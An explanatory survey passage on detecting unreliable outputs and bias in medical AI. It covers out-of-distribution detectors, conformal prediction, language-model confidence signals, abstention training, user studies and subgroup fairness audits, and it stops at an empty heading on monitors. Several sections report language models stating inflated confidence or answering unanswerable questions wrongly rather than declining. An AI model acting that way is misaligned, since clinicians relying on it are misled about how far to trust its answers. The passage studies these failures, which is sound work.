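These checks do not depend on the features the classifier learned, so they can react to smoke that those features don't capture. The operator can also act on a message such as "the image is underexposed". But the checks can pass a knee X-ray that has the same brightness and contrast as a chest X-ray, or a well-exposed image in which the heart hides a pneumonia. They can also reject poor images that the model would have read correctly, as happened with the blurred runways.

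### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers most often grade detectors by AUC, which papers on detectors usually write as AUROC. The score's meaning depends on which cases the researchers wanted the detector to rank higher, such as wrong answers or unfamiliar images.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one. The second way to grade a detector therefore fixes the coverage, the share of cases that the tool lets through without a warning, and reports the error rate among those cases, known as the risk. For a threshold $\tau$,

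$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases with } s \le \tau}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{errors with } s \le \tau}{\text{cases with } s \le \tau}$$

Gogulapati's classifier was wrong on 708 of its 10,000 test photographs. This table shows how many errors remained among the accepted photographs for each of three detectors: the highest probability, a simple distance to the centre of the predicted category, and a statistical combination of the highest probability, entropy and the distance.

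| Coverage | Highest probability (AUC 0.92) | Distance (AUC 0.82) | Blend (AUC 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 461 | 286 |

At 90% coverage, the highest probability and the blend perform almost equally well, despite the gap in AUC. Each puts warnings on 1,000 photographs and catches about 60% of the errors, and 42% of its warnings are correct. At 50% coverage, the blend lets through four times as many errors as the highest probability does, so a buyer needs to know the coverage at which the tool will run. The results come from one training run on one set of photographs, and Gogulapati did not test stronger distance measures such as Mahalanobis distance.

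Even when a detector has a high AUC, most of its warnings can also be false alarms, because the AUC does not depend on how rare doubtful cases are. In the surgical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the collections of unfamiliar images were on average almost 60 times the size of the familiar one. In a hospital, familiar images outnumber unfamiliar ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 108 flags, of which only 9 are for unfamiliar images.

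### Foreign images and subtle changes

Detectors often do well on test images that are obviously different from the training data. Images from the hospital's new scanner are harder to detect because they are the same kind of picture with slightly different contrast. Gutbrod and colleagues measured this difference in performance using a model that looks for dividing cells in slides of tumour tissue. The table shows how well five detectors separated familiar slides from three kinds of unfamiliar ones, measured by AUC.

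| Detector | Other scanner | Other tumour types | Other kinds of specimen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The first four detectors could hardly recognise slides from another scanner. They compute their scores from the classifier's last layers, which need not preserve much information about the scanner to identify cells. The detector that uses all the layers succeeded, but the researchers had tuned it on sample images from the other tumour types, several of which also came from other scanners. A hospital that has no images from its next scanner cannot assume it will get the same result. The all-layer detector's score also dropped to 0.72 and 0.74 on two tumour types whose slides came from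 the same laboratory and scanner as the familiar ones, so it was evidently better at recognising new equipment than new content.

The nearest-neighbour method can detect some new scanners easily. On brain scans, it achieved an AUC of 0.98 at recognising images from a scanner that the researchers had left out of training. But it can fail on images of an unrelated subject. When the model for surgical instruments received pictures of polyps in the bowel, the method's AUC was only 0.31. Almost none of those pictures contain an instrument, so they fitted very well into the model's "no instrument" category.

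More elaborate detectors help, but the size of the gain depends on the test. One of them, ViM, combines the energy score with a measure based on the internal features. It finds the directions in which the training images hardly vary and measures how far a new image departs along them. On the moderately unfamiliar images in all three of Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks, ViM averaged 0.81, single-layer Mahalanobis distance 0.79 and the highest probability 0.53. On MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) found a much smaller gap between ViM (0.88) and the highest probability (0.86). Its own detector, which reached 0.94, uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns how probable each combination of features is. It takes those features from five stages of the classifier instead of only the last.

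How detectors rank on everyday photographs is a poor guide to how they will rank in hospitals. Gutbrod and colleagues found that detectors based on probabilities did better on photographs, while those based on features did better on medical images. They suggest this is because medical images vary less and so form tighter clusters, but they leave the explanation open.

The studies had different targets, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Gogulapati, who found that the highest probability beat a simple distance, and Sadib and colleagues, who found that it beat disagreement between models. Gogulapati looked for wrong answers among familiar images, as did Sadib and colleagues in that comparison. On such images, a probability near 50% is good evidence of a possible error. Gutbrod and colleagues looked for unfamiliar images, on which the probability itself is untrustworthy.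 A hospital worried about both problems could run two detectors with separate thresholds and messages, though this would produce more warnings. Combining the scores into one is riskier, since Gogulapati's blend was worse at finding errors than the highest probability alone.

An error detector can also get worse at the same time as the model it monitors. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects pixel by pixel. Light noise and blur reduced the overlap between the model's outline and the true one from 0.76 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced the uncertainty score's AUC for finding wrong pixels from 0.77 to 0.65. Under heavy noise and blur, the overlap fell to 0.19 while the AUC stayed at about 0.65. The uncertainty score was still better than chance, but most pixels were now wrong, and the score could not efficiently pick out the few that were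 right.

### Conformal prediction

A detector's score does not determine the threshold for flagging a prediction as unreliable. Conformal prediction uses data to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. It outputs a set of answers, rather than a single one, designed to contain the true answer at a rate the hospital chooses. It works with any classifier, even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated.

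Suppose a new version of the hospital's model chooses between pneumonia, fluid around the lung, a partly collapsed lung and a normal chest. The hospital accepts that the set will miss the true answer 10% of the time, so $\alpha = 0.1$.

1. The hospital sets aside $n = 999$ X-rays that played no part in training and whose true answers it knows. These are the calibration cases.
2. The software gives each one a score, $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
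3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is $1000 \times 0.9 = 900$, so the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the 900th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.78.
4. For a new X-ray, the set contains every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With a cut-off of 0.78, an answer needs a probability of at least 22% to be included in the set. For one new X-ray, the model gives pneumonia 55%, fluid 27%, partial collapse 12% and normal 6%, so the set is {pneumonia, fluid}. A larger set indicates more doubt. If the model had given pneumonia 96%, the set would have contained only pneumonia, and if it had given every answer 25%, the set would have contained all four.

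The guarantee follows from a simple argument about rank. Suppose the new X-ray comes from the same source as the 999 calibration X-rays, so that nothing but chance distinguishes it from them. Add the score of its true answer to the other 999. Ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 positions, and it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. Whenever it is, it lies below the cut-off, so the true answer is in the set. In symbols,

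$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model would often give the true answer a low probability, which would raise the cut-off and lengthen the sets. The sets would still contain the true answer 90% of the time, but a doctor would learn little from a set that lists all four answers.

The 90% is also an average over all new cases and all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With 999 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular sample usually lies between 88% and 92%. The rate may also vary between groups of patients, and it may be lower for the sets that look most certain. Suppose that 600 of the sets for 1,000 X-rays contain a single answer. The guarantee allows about 100 misses, and if all of them fall among those 600, one in six of the single answers is wrong.

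A related method applies the guarantee to the cases that the tool accepts. Gogulapati tested thresholds on 1,000 calibration photographs. One threshold accepted 846, of which the classifier had misclassified 15, or 1.8%. That rate could be low by chance, so Gogulapati calculated an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for the 315 combinations of detector, threshold and sample size tried. The bound was 4.0%, which met the target of 5%. The threshold accepted 85% of the 10,000 test photographs, with an error rate of 2.1% among those accepted.

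Such guarantees are harder to meet with small samples. With only 250 calibration photographs, the best threshold that met the target accepted 71% of the test photographs, and the distance detector could not meet the target at any threshold.

### Why the guarantee lapses when conditions change

Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Conformal prediction formally requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. A new scanner breaks this condition because its images differ systematically from the old ones.

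Suppose the model performs worse on the new images, and the true answer's score stays below 0.78 for only 70% of them. The sets then contain the true answer only 70% of the time, but the software still reports 90% because it has no correct answers to check them against. The sets may get longer, which would be a clue, but they stay short if the model makes confident mistakes. To restore the guarantee, the hospital has to collect labelled X-rays from the new scanner and calculate a new cut-off.

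Tests on outside data show how far performance can fall. The next two studies chose thresholds on labelled images from the original source instead of using conformal sets, so they also relied on new images resembling those. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tested a model that detects diseases in photographs of the back of the eye, with a threshold meant to give 95% accuracy on accepted images.

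| Test images | Images accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 88% | 94.7% |
| First outside collection | 67% | 85.0% |
| Second outside collection | 59% | 66.5% |

The threshold accepted fewer of the outside images, so the detector did respond to the change, but not nearly enough to maintain the accuracy.

Sadib and colleagues saw the same pattern with their thyroid ensemble, which recommends a biopsy, recommends against one, or refers the image to a radiologist. They set its thresholds so that 95% of the biopsies it recommended would find cancer. On images from the original source, 95% of its biopsy recommendations were for cancers, and it referred 31% of images. With the same thresholds on 614 images from another collection, only 62% of its biopsy recommendations were for cancers, and it referred 63% of images. With stricter thresholds,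 which they had chosen in advance for this outside test, 77% of its biopsy recommendations were for cancers, and it referred 84% of images.

Part of the drop came from a difference in how common cancer was, rather than from image quality. Cancer was present in 71% of the original images but only 38% of the outside ones, and when cancer is rarer, a larger share of positive findings are false. Even if the ensemble had classified cancers and harmless lumps as accurately as before, this difference alone would have reduced the 95% to about 83%. The rest of the fall, from 83% to 62%, suggests that the ensemble was reading the images less accurately. The guarantee can therefore fail when a hospital begins to serve a different population, even if its equipment stays the same.

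### Conformal tests for unfamiliar inputs

Conformal methods can still help to detect the change. For this purpose, the software compares how unfamiliar the images are and ignores the answers. It takes any score of unfamiliarity $u$, such as the distance to the nearest training images, and calculates it for the calibration X-rays and the new one. The result is a p-value, roughly the share of calibration images that are at least as strange as the new one:

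$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose only 11 of the 999 calibration X-rays are at least as far from the training data as the new one. Then $p = 12/1000 = 0.012$. If the hospital flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it flags this one. By the same argument about rank, the test flags at most 5% of familiar images on average. The calibration images must be separate from the training images used to measure distance. Otherwise, each calibration image would be at a distance of zero from itself, and every new image would look strange by comparison. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, includes a conformal test for unfamiliar inputs.

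This guarantee covers only images like the old ones, so it still holds when a new scanner arrives, but it does not ensure that the test catches any particular share of the new images. If the unfamiliarity score cannot distinguish the two scanners, the test flags about 5% of images from each. With detectors as weak as the first four in the tumour-slide table, the test would fail to flag most images from the new scanner.

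An answer set can also be empty, which a tool can treat as a rejection. If the model were accurate enough for the cut-off to fall to 0.40, an answer would need a probability of at least 60%, and an X-ray whose top answer had 45% would get an empty set. This catches only low-confidence predictions. The surgical model labelled robotic instruments "grasper" with 94% confidence, so the set would contain only that wrong answer.

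A tool can combine the two steps by rejecting unfamiliar images first and building answer sets for the rest. The hospital should then calculate the cut-off from calibration images that passed the same filter, so that they remain comparable with the new images that pass it. Familiar X-rays that pass keep their 90% guarantee. If an X-ray from the new scanner passes, its answer set looks like the others but has no guarantee.

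## Uncertainty signals from language models

When a doctor asks a language model such as ChatGPT about a drug, it answers in sentences rather than choosing from a list, which undermines most of the methods for classifiers. Conformal prediction goes through a list of possible answers and keeps or drops each one, but nobody can list every sentence a language model might write, and many of those sentences express the same fact. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare a case with the training data, but the training text of a large commercial model is vast and companies often keep it secret, so a hospital can't tell whether a question about a rare disease is unlike anything in it. A single answer can also combine a correct diagnosis with an invented dose, and one score for the whole answer doesn't show the doctor which part to check.

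### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of that exact wording:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_i p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A low probability may only mean that there were many ways to phrase the answer. If a model is equally likely to write "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", neither wording can have a probability above 50%, no matter how clear the fact is.

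When a model's answer is a single letter, the probability it assigns to that letter can serve as a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice exam questions, and the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75. For short trivia answers, they showed a version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score, which had an AUC of 0.78.

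Token probabilities can greatly overstate how often a model is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model tries to pick it out of 24. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece an average probability of 97% but was right 53% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities brought the average down to 53% but did not make them better at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones (AUC 0.64 before, 0.62 after). The researchers had no access to token probabilities for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

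### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and requested a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

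$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence every time scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing this way, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

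Calibration also varies widely among newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence would be hard to use for warnings because it barely varies. In the buried condition, the model gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence and only five with 60% to 89%. A tool that flagged those five would have caught four wrong answers but missed 22 among the other 118.

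Stated confidence can be more informative on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach. It stated its odds for each one before trying. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit, and on the remaining 87 the odds ranked successes above failures with an AUC of 0.714.

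### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when the question is repeated. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked for its target, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary confabulations, and detect them in three steps:

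1. The software puts the same question to the model ten times.
2. A second model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose the ten answers about sotorasib are all worded differently, but seven mean G12C, two mean G12D and one names another protein. The semantic entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.16 bits. If ten differently worded answers about the capital of France all mean Paris, the semantic entropy is 0. Entropy computed over exact wordings would be 3.32 bits in both cases.

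Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The models tested, including LLaMA 2, are several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

The method can also handle answers that mix true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. Software split each biography into individual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. It then collected three new answers to every question and checked whether they agreed with the claim. A tool built this way could flag an invented dose without flagging a correct diagnosis in the same answer.

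When a model has learned a common misconception, it repeats it every time, so semantic entropy is low and the tool doesn't flag the error. The tool can also flag correct answers if it sorts them too finely. In one case, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, and the software counted them as different. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports that generating ten answers per question takes too much computation in many practical cases, and sorting those answers can require comparing up to 45 pairs. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work, although such a gate would miss errors that a model makes consistently.

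### Separate checking models

A checking model can score an answer without asking the question again. It usually reads the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it writes, and learns from examples which patterns go with errors. The one Farquhar and colleagues trained reached an average AUC of 0.687. It also had the new-scanner problem, doing worse when the questions came from a different collection than its training examples.

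In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a checker to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Nobody has to mark answers right or wrong to train it, and once trained it needs only one answer from the model. But because it predicts semantic entropy, it should also miss the errors a model makes consistently. It also reads the model's hidden states, which a hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't see.

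### Training a model to answer "I don't know"

Under ordinary exam marking, a wrong answer loses no points, so a guess with a 10% chance of success scores better on average than a blank. Jackson, Keating and colleagues argue in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that most benchmarks score answers this way and so reinforce overconfidence during training. Their benchmark adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 50%.

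In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a model learned to write "I don't know" for a reward $c$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and a sentence in each prompt conveyed the value of $c$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above $c$. A hospital could then set a high $c$ for questions about doses and a lower one for general background.

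*PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to be helpful tend to answer even unanswerable questions, and that further training in reasoning makes them worse at declining. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated confidence was more accurate when it used more than the lowest reasoning effort (Brier score 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.141 at the low one, where lower is better). These results are compatible because the first concern how a model is trained, and the second concerns how much computation a trained model uses on a question.

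Some less accurate models decline more reliably than the most accurate current model when they don't have the right answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, compared with 4% of the time for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

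Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a cautious model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 2 incorrectly, and declines 38. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the cautious model would score 54 and Fable 5.2 would score 43.

### What users infer from an ordinary answer

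Most users see none of these scores and judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this by asking 301 participants in the United States to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

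Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers had the models write explanations beginning with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed each participant one version per question. They then kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's probability. In this subset, people's estimates of whether the answers were correct were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The result is a simulation based on existing ratings, and no participant used a matched system throughout.

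Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. A person who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one, and when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

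### A warning rule built on the model's own doubt

Matched wording also depends on a good internal signal, and Poelitz and colleagues did not find one in their puzzle. In a separate request, they asked three models to divide 100% probability among the 24 pieces, then used the entropy of that distribution to detect wrong choices. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.66 when the models received the pieces as images. The table shows what would happen if a tool warned whenever the entropy was at or above its median.

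| Model | Choices that were wrong | Errors caught | Right choices wrongly flagged | Warning precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 57% | 46% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 57% | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 68% | 41% | 45% |

For every 100 choices by GPT-5.5, the rule would catch about 23 of 33 errors and raise about 27 false alarms. With GPT-4.1, its warnings would be only slightly more accurate than random ones.

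Entropy reflected some causes of error but not others. It rose steeply when the person's instructions became vague. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose sharply but entropy hardly changed, because the models often shifted probability to a single look-alike instead of spreading it out. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on only 16.7%.

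Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded moves to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who decided whether to accept or question each one. Only 36% of the moves were right. Most participants could not see the board and had to rely on the AI's message. One group saw the original message, and another saw it with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the message with that description and, on some moves, an expression of doubt. For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to add doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they used the model's own entropy to decide which moves to add it to. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

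| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43 |
| Message and description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, hedges on errors only | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, hedges from the model's entropy | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and visible board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

Hedges placed on every wrong move and no others helped about as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the model's own signal did no better than the description alone, and the small difference between those two groups could be chance. Of the 42 moves that the entropy rule flagged, 29 were wrong, a warning precision of 69%, compared with an error rate of 64% across all moves. On the 13 right moves it flagged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. On the errors it missed, acceptance was 62%, compared with 56% when nobody saw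 hedges, a hint that people read the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Participants judged recordings and could not ask the AI anything, so a live partner might have recovered from some of the false alarms.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A tool can show uncertainty for individual words, for steps in the reasoning or for the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these three options in a study of 192 people, split into four groups of 48. All had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Everyone saw the same text from the model, which was wrong on four of the questions. They could also open the links in the model's answers or search the web.

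The first group saw no uncertainty signal. The second saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities. The third saw the relation-level signal, a diagram of the central claim and the arguments for and against it, with the model's stated uncertainty about each. The fourth saw a bar with one stated percentage for the whole answer. Stars mark significant differences from the group with no signal.

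| | No signal | Words | Relations | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 73%* | 67% | 66% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 65% | 65% | 62% |

None of the three signals improved accuracy. Shaded words made people more likely to agree with the model, and this effect did not differ significantly between the model's right and wrong answers. The other two signals lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People also checked less when they saw the relation-level diagram. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a signal, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

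The three signals differed in level of detail, but each also had its own display, and one came from token probabilities while the other two came from stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, but because of them, the drop in checking may come from the diagram's tidy layout of arguments rather than from uncertainty about each step.

Less checking would be a gain if people skipped only right answers, which is roughly what happened with web searches. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, so they investigated about as many wrong answers as the group without a signal. The same was not true of opening links. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who opened links on 56 of 100 questions without regard to correctness would check about 28 wrong answers. The diagram group made 32 checks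 per 100 questions, and just under two thirds of them, or about 20, were of wrong answers.

Losing those checks matters because the signal and the answer come from the same model. If the model learned a wrong dose from its training text, it may state that dose with high confidence, and repeated answers will agree. A medical guideline can expose the error because it does not depend on the model. Checking less did not measurably reduce accuracy in this experiment, perhaps because the questions were so hard for people without medical training that checking rarely helped. One participant who reported verifying answers carefully still got only half of them right. Skipping the source is a greater loss for a doctor who can understand it.

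## How software detects bias

An uncertainty signal concerns a model's answer to one case. Bias here means a systematic difference between groups of people in a model's error rates or recommendations, whatever the cause. A model can be biased even when none of its answers looks doubtful. The cause may be prejudice in old records, too few training examples, or a disease that is harder to see in some patients.

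### Three measures that pull apart

Let $G$ be a person's group, $Y$ the truth (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), $\hat{Y}$ the model's yes-or-no answer and $S$ its stated probability. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a yes:

$$s_g = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = g)$$

The missed-case rate is the share of a group's true cases that get a no:

$$m_g = P(\hat{Y} = 0 \mid Y = 1,\, G = g)$$

Calibration within groups means that a stated probability is accurate in each group separately. Of the patients in group $g$ who get 70%, for example, 70% have pneumonia:

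$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = q,\, G = g) = q$$

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, note that developers rarely check calibration for a whole population, let alone within groups.

When the disease is more common in one group, the three measures generally cannot all be equal. For a model that answers only yes or no, calibration within groups requires a yes to be right equally often in every group. Call that share $v_g$, and call the group's base rate, the share who have the disease, $p_g$. There are two ways to work out the share of a group that has pneumonia and gets a yes, and they must agree:

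$$s_g \times v_g = p_g \times (1 - m_g)$$

If $s$, $v$ and $m$ are the same in two groups, then $p$ must be the same too, unless the model finds no cases at all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones have pneumonia, and the model finds 90% of the cases in each group, which is 180 and 90. If 75% of its positive results are correct in each group, it gives positive results for 240 older patients and 120 younger ones, so the selection rates are 24% and 12%. Raising the younger group's rate to 24% would require positive results for another 120 healthy younger people, and only 37.5% of the positive results in that group would then be correct.

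Somebody therefore has to choose a measure. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue that the choice depends on the decision. When a court decides on parole, the important error is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. When a bank makes loans, one might argue for equal selection rates. For pneumonia, the missed-case rate is the natural measure, and equal selection rates would make little sense if older patients are ill more often.

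### How many cases it takes

Suppose the model finds 900 of 1,000 pneumonia cases in one group and 16 of 20 in another. It seems to miss cases twice as often in the small group, 20% against 10%. But the 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%, which includes 90%. If the model's true rate were 90% in both groups, it would miss four or more out of 20 cases about 13% of the time. The gap may therefore be due to chance, or it may be much larger than it looks, since a true rate of 60% is also within that interval.

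With 160 of 200 cases found, the interval would shrink to between 74% and 85%, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A hospital that sees 20 such cases a year would need ten years to collect 200.

Comparing the best group with the worst makes the problem harder, since some group always comes last. If a model's true detection rate were 90% in each of five groups, and each group had 20 cases, the best and worst measured rates would still differ by about 15 percentage points on average, by chance.

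### Fixed-group audits

The simplest tool compares groups chosen in advance. It needs a group label for every person and, for error rates, the true answer. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, built a typical example for an invented model that rates employees as below, meeting or above requirements. The user picks attributes such as gender and ethnicity, and the software computes ten measures for every combination of them. It compares each measure with the figure for everyone outside the group and highlights the difference if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. In one case, the model gave the top rating to none of the Hispanic men who deserved it, but to 85% of the deserving employees in the comparison group.

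Two genders and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, and ten measures for each make 100 comparisons. Even with a perfectly fair model, about five of them would fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0005 here. This makes problems in small groups harder to detect. If the normal detection rate is 90%, five misses among the 20 pneumonia cases would trigger a flag at the 0.05 limit, but it would take eight at 0.0005.

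The report's layout also matters. In a study with 16 people who build models, Law and colleagues found that participants often wanted to look into measures the software had not highlighted, but tended to give those measures less thought when the report listed only the highlighted ones.

An audit can also show where a gap arises, which affects how to repair it. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two hospitals that record race. No classifier at either hospital showed a significant difference between race groups in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. But at the shared threshold, 107 classifiers had significantly different false positive rates at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays that did not show the finding. At the other hospital,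 54 did, with a median gap of 6.

The two results are compatible. Suppose the threshold is 50, and patients in one group score ten points higher than equally ill patients in the other. This shift doesn't change the order within each group, so each group's AUC stays the same, but more healthy people in the higher-scoring group cross the threshold. More of that group's sick people cross it too, so the model misses fewer cases there. Consistent with this, Lotfinia and colleagues found that the group with the fewest false positives tended to have the most missed cases. They advise developers and hospitals to examine the threshold for each group before retraining the model, though they did not test this approach.

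Their study also shows how an audit can mislead. All 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other. If the researchers had pooled the data, they could have mistaken a difference between the hospitals for a difference between races. They also resampled whole patients instead of single images, because X-rays of the same person are not independent.

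### Automatic search for badly served subgroups

A model may perform well for women and for people over 80 but poorly for women over 80. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that studies of models that can decline to answer usually check fairness only for broad groups, which leaves such gaps unexamined.

Models can also do badly on subgroups that aren't demographic. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied a model that looks for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

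Software can check every combination of recorded attributes, or train a second model to predict the first one's errors and then report the kinds of patient for whom it predicts many. Either way, the number of candidate subgroups grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, four race groups and three types of insurance make 96 subgroups. If 960 pneumonia cases were spread evenly over them, each would have ten. A model that found 90% of cases in every subgroup would still, by chance, appear to find 70% or fewer in about seven of them. A search for the worst results will pick out those seven, so the hospital has to check each on new patients before acting.

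A search through recorded attributes also can't find a subgroup defined by a feature nobody recorded, such as the chest tube. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) proposes learning the groups from the data instead of naming them beforehand. But a learned group may not match any description a doctor would recognise.

### Monitors that run alongside the system

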